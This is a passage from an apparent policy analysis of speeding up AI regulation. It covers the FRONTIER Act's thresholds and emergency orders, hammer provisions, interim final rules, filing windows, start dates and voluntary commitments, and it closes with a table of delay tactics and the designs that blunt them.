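The threshold is still 10^25, so nobody knows how hard governments or companies would fight a change. A drawback of this design is that a few officials can decide which companies have to meet expensive duties. The Parliament or the Council can revoke this power, which gives some protection against misuse.

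California came close to a similar system with the Legislature's *SB 1047*, which was vetoed. Under the bill, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. This would have been faster than waiting for legislators to change it, but opponents could have commented on each yearly regulation and then sued over it.

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds can only go up, and an increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. Unusually, delay would work against developers hoping to escape the law, because a late increase would leave more models covered.

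### Hammer provisions

A hammer provision is a statutory default that takes effect if an agency misses its deadline. Congress adopted hammer provisions for hazardous waste after the EPA missed an ordinary deadline. A 1976 law gave the EPA 18 months to write its main hazardous waste rules, but the agency issued most of them about two years late and its landfill standards more than four years late.

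In 1984 Congress banned companies from putting untreated hazardous waste in the ground and gave the EPA five deadlines, from November 1986 to May 1990, to set treatment standards for different groups of waste. Companies could bury waste that met a standard. If the EPA missed either of the first two deadlines, the ban applied in full to that group. If it missed either of the next two, companies could keep using landfills that met strict construction standards, provided they certified that no practical treatment was available. From May 1990 the full ban applied to every listed waste that still had no standard.

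The EPA issued a rule by each of the five dates, although it left some wastes in the middle groups under the milder default until 1990. The hammer was probably a large part of the reason, because a late rule would normally benefit a chemical manufacturer but could now leave it with nowhere to put its waste. Congress had also settled more of the policy itself, which left the EPA with less to decide.

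The rules had flaws. In 1989 the federal appeals court in Washington found that the EPA hadn't adequately explained its standards for solvents, and in 1992 it struck down parts of the last rule, though neither ruling ended the whole programme. The rush to meet the deadlines can't have helped, but the rules might have had the same flaws without it.

Congress set a milder default for food labeling rules in 1990. If the FDA missed its deadline, its own proposed rules would become final. The FDA was about two months late, so the proposals had legal force until the final rules replaced them in January 1993. This kind of default suits technical subjects because the agency has at least drafted the text and received comments on it.

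The FRONTIER Act sets no consequence if the Under Secretary misses the 180-day deadlines. Congress could add one by keeping state frontier AI laws in force until the federal rules are final. Like a time limit on preemption, this would give developers a reason to help the agency finish. Developers would have to meet both state and federal duties for a while, but the duties are similar, so the extra cost should be small.

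Congress would have to choose carefully the default that applies until the rules are ready. If that default barred new models, a developer with a strong model already on the market might prefer the rules to be late. Companies also wouldn't believe a very harsh default, since they would expect legislators to postpone it at the last minute, as EU legislators did with the AI Act's high-risk duties.

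### Rules that take effect before the comments

An interim final rule removes the wait between proposal and final rule, when outsiders have the most formal opportunities to slow an agency down.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip advance comment if it has "good cause" to find that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), agencies generally call comment impracticable when a statute gives them too little time, and contrary to the public interest in an emergency. They call it unnecessary for technical corrections, or when the statute leaves them nothing to decide.

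GAO found that agencies issued 128 major rules without an earlier proposal between January 2013 and January 2025, about one in nine of all major rules. Of these, 116 were interim final rules and 12 were direct final rules, which take effect on a set date unless the agency receives adverse comments. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the interim final rules, or 71 percent. They relied on the public interest in 75 of these, impracticability in 53 and lack of need in 13, often combining grounds. Most of the other interim final rules relied on a different exemption or on a statute that waived advance comment.

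The pandemic accounted for 55 of the 128 interim rules GAO counted. The remaining 73 come to about six a year, so agencies don't issue them routinely. The Small Business Administration issued 31 of the 128, and the departments responsible for health, agriculture and veterans issued another 45. Much of these agencies' work is giving out loans, payments and benefits, and few people sue to stop a payment. GAO's count is therefore weak evidence that an agency could impose costly duties on AI developers in the same way.

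A 2021 rule on surprise medical bills is a closer comparison. Congress had passed a law to protect patients from these bills starting in January 2022, and the responsible agencies issued an interim final rule in July 2021. They accepted that ordinary rulemaking might have finished before January, but argued that it would have left the companies covered too little time to prepare. An agency carrying out an AI statute with a fixed start date could make the same argument.

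Courts don't always accept an agency's reasons for skipping public comment. In January 2012 the EPA issued an interim rule that let the engine maker Navistar keep selling truck engines that exceeded a pollution limit if it paid penalties. Its competitors sued, and five months later an appeals court annulled the rule because the EPA had no good cause to skip comment. OSHA can issue emergency workplace standards without advance comment under its own statute, but only against a "grave danger". Opponents challenged six of its first ten emergency standards in court, and only one of the six survived.

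Agencies are more likely to succeed in defending a rule issued without prior public comment when the emergency is plain. In January 2022 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the government enforce an interim rule requiring Covid vaccination for staff at federally funded health facilities. It accepted that waiting for comments would have delayed vaccination past the winter flu season. In 2020 the Court held that an agency can take comments on an interim rule and then issue a valid final rule without publishing a separate proposal.

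That 2020 ruling makes the gamble more attractive. Suppose an agency needs twelve months to draft an AI rule and eighteen more to finish it after comments. An interim rule would apply eighteen months sooner. Even if there were a 50% chance that a court would suspend it immediately, the expected gain would be nine months. The agency could still finish the ordinary rule on the original schedule if it had asked for comments when it issued the interim rule. Developers would bear much of the risk, because they might pay to comply with a rule that a court then annulled.

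The public can usually comment on an interim final rule, but only after it is issued. Agencies asked for comments on 99 percent of the interim final rules in GAO's review and received some on 94 percent. In GAO's previous review, from 2012, agencies had asked for comments on 77 of 123 major rules issued without a proposal, and had never responded or issued a follow-up rule for 26 of the 77. Once a rule is in force, an agency has little reason to respond quickly to its critics.

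Congress can remove most of the legal risk by authorising interim rules in the statute, as it did for pandemic loans to small businesses. The FRONTIER Act would instead require ordinary procedure. The Under Secretary could still claim that the 180-day deadline made comment impracticable, but courts have often held that a deadline alone doesn't justify skipping comment.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

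Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover development and a company's internal use as well as public release. The power doesn't depend on any of the bill's rules, so the Secretary could use it from the day the bill became law. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the longest sequence would run like this:

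| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order needs a written finding. The Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time. The developer can apply at any point to have the order lifted. The Secretary has 14 days to answer but can quickly reject repeat applications that contain nothing new.

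Only the federal trial court in Washington could review a final order. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days, and filing a lawsuit wouldn't suspend the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

A developer could still use the hearing to cause delay. If it applied on day 10, the Secretary would have only five days between the last date for a decision and the end of the provisional order. If the decision slipped past day 45, the order would lapse. The Secretary couldn't then issue a final order, because that requires a provisional order still in force, and couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Because a delay of less than a week could end the restrictions, the developer would have a strong reason to submit large amounts of evidence late. The Secretary could refuse extra time, but a rushed decision would be easier to challenge in court. Congress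 could prevent this by extending the provisional order until the Secretary had decided, with a limit of perhaps 60 days.

If the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, a final order would also need an assessment that applied them. Published methods would make orders more predictable and easier to defend, but they would add work to a 45-day schedule, so a cautious Secretary might decide not to publish any.

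The limits on lawsuits do not apply to claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. A developer could bring such a claim while a provisional order was in force, perhaps in a court outside Washington. Judges would be reluctant to block an order meant to prevent an imminent catastrophe, but a preliminary injunction would defeat the tight timetable.

Nobody could force the Secretary to act. The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, as the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms. If the Secretary hesitated, no other agency could step in on that ground. Licensed verifiers would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but there may be no licensed verifiers for years.

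Emergency powers are fast, but they work only if officials decide to use them. On 13 March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, three days after a crash in Ethiopia, and kept it grounded for 20 months. No rulemaking could have moved that fast. But the same model had crashed in Indonesia the previous October, and the FAA had let it keep flying with new instructions for pilots. The FAA could have grounded it then, so the delay came from officials' judgement of the risk.

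A mistaken 45-day order against a model that earned $1 billion a year would cost its developer about $123 million, and the developer could not ask a court to review the evidence until there was a final order. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence at a hearing, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary had chosen, would also be the judge. The 45-day limit leaves room for delay, but an open-ended order would do more harm to a developer facing an unfounded accusation.

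### Filing windows and a single court

A legislature can require challengers to sue within a short period and in a specified court, as the Clean Air Act does for nationwide pollution rules. Challengers then can't pick a sympathetic judge or challenge the rule a decade later.

The 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or lose access to the American market gave challengers 165 days to sue and allowed only the federal appeals court in Washington to hear their cases. ByteDance sued within two weeks. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, 268 days after it was signed and two days before it took effect, and no court suspended it in the meantime. The delay came afterwards, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law and kept extending the order for about a year while the companies arranged a sale. Faster court review doesn't prevent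 this kind of delay, because the government can still choose not to enforce the law.

A filing window also needs to stop companies from raising the same objection later, when the government tries to penalise them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that a trial court in an enforcement case need not follow an agency's reading of a statute merely because the time to challenge that reading has passed. Congress can bar these late challenges if it does so clearly. The FRONTIER Act would bar developers from contesting a final emergency order in an enforcement case, but it sets no filing window and names no court for lawsuits against its three rules. Opponents of those rules would therefore normally have six years to sue and a choice of courts.

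States can limit what a challenger wins in a constitutional case, even though they can't choose which federal judge hears it. The RAISE Act has a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part, such as the requirement to publish risk summaries.

A short window for challenging rules favours companies with lawyers who monitor each new one. A startup founded after the window closed could only petition the agency to change a rule that had become absurd. AI rules could become absurd quickly, so a short window makes more sense if the agency also has to review each rule every year or two.

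### Firm dates and dates that depend on something else

New York has used both fixed start dates and start dates that depend on rulemaking. The RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 whether or not the state has written any rules. A 2024 law meant to protect children from addictive social media feeds would, as enacted, take effect 180 days after the attorney general issued the rules needed to enforce it, according to Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1505* (2024). The attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, about fifteen months after the governor signed the law. Even if the rules had become final that day, the law would not have applied until March 2026, nearly 21 months after signing. Any comments or lawsuits that delayed the rules would push that date back further.

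One advantage of a floating date is that nobody has to comply before the guidance exists. The best compromise may be a date tied to the guidance but with a final deadline, as the European Commission proposed for the AI Act's high-risk duties before legislators chose fixed dates.

Legislators can also set different start dates for different duties. Incident reporting and publishing safety frameworks need little guidance, so they can start on a firm early date. Duties that depend on technical standards can start later, with an official substitute, such as the AI Act's common specifications, ready in case the standards are late. Officials would have to start drafting the substitute well before the deadline, which the EU did not do for its high-risk duties.

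The FRONTIER Act requires developers to hire a licensed verifier, but it sets no fixed date or final deadline for that duty to take effect. A deadline of, say, three years after enactment would give officials and applicants a reason to finish licensing. If no verifier were ready by then, developers could use an auditor that met the bill's existing requirements for the yearly compliance audit.

### Voluntary commitments

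Governments can avoid rulemaking by asking companies for voluntary commitments. AI companies made such commitments when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

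Companies have to hire auditors within 93 days of the signing, and the standards are due within 124 days. Both deadlines are shorter than the FRONTIER Act's 180 days for rules. There was no proposal to comment on, and nobody had a reason to sue. But because the auditors are due a month before the standards, they might have to start by checking each company against its own promises.

Earlier commitments were hard to enforce. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. Several hadn't done so when that summit opened, and they faced no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, which gives public promises some legal force, but a company can usually avoid that risk by announcing a change of policy. Developers that haven't signed the commitments have no duties under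 them, and those that refuse to sign may be among the ones that most need checking.

Voluntary commitments can still speed up legislation. When California's legislators required developers to publish safety frameworks, the major ones were already doing so, which made the requirement easier to accept and harder to oppose as impractical. But companies can also use voluntary commitments to delay a law, by arguing that legislators should first see whether the commitments work. That argument would be less useful if the commitments expired on a set date and binding duties then applied.

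### What speed can cost

A faster process gives officials less time to find their mistakes. Agencies reported on economic effects for only 66 percent of the rules in GAO's 2026 review, and less often for rules written during the pandemic. The missing analysis may matter little for a rule that sends out payments everyone wants quickly, but it would matter more for an AI rule that could delay a useful model or require a test that measures the wrong thing.

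Skipping advance comment also reduces some groups' influence more than others'. Large developers would still talk to officials during drafting, as factory owners did with the EPA, while advocacy groups and small companies depend more on the formal comment period. Skipping it to avoid industry's delay tactics could therefore produce a rule that favours industry more. An agency could reduce this risk by disclosing its meetings and inviting outside researchers to comment on the draft for two or three weeks.

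Fast procedures can also be used to weaken rules quickly. A later administration could use an interim final rule to suspend AI duties, or a delegated act to raise the threshold until they covered almost nobody. Duties in a statute are the safest from such changes because legislators have to vote to remove them, though an unwilling government can still decline to enforce them. This is a strong reason to put the duties that most need to last in the statute and leave only the details to quicker procedures.

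These drawbacks are easiest to justify for duties that are simple to meet and correct. An unnecessary incident report would take a developer a few hours of staff time, but a mistaken limit on releases could erase a year's lead over its rivals, and a company facing that loss is much more likely to sue. Legislators can therefore get most of the speed they want by expediting reporting duties, while giving tests and release conditions a more thorough review.

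| Tactic or source of delay | Designs that blunt it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mass comment campaigns | Duties in the statute; software that groups duplicates | Campaigns can target legislators |
| Long technical comments | Duties in the statute; interim final rules | A court may find no good cause |
| Repeated petitions | Deadlines for answers, as in section 505(q); limits on repeat requests | Officials answer petitions ahead of other work |
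| Lawsuits seeking a stay of a rule | Short filing window; one court; no automatic stay | Higher courts can still suspend the rule |
| Constitutional challenges to state laws | Clauses that keep the rest of the law in force | A judge can still block the most contested duty |
| Slow work by an agency or the White House | Hammer provisions; duties in the statute | Rushed rules, or a default that legislators won't allow to take effect |
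| Waiting for an election | Duties in the statute; early firm dates | A new government may not enforce the law |
| Late technical standards | Firm latest date; official substitute such as common specifications | Companies may have little time to prepare |
| Lobbying to move a start date | Early start for duties that need no guidance | Legislators can always amend the law |
| Preemption before federal duties apply | State laws stay in force until federal rules are final | Two sets of duties for a time |
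| Outdated thresholds | Delegated acts; designation of single models | Lobbying moves to the officials who decide |
| Refusal to enforce or act in an emergency | None of these designs works well | Pressure from voters, Congress and the press |
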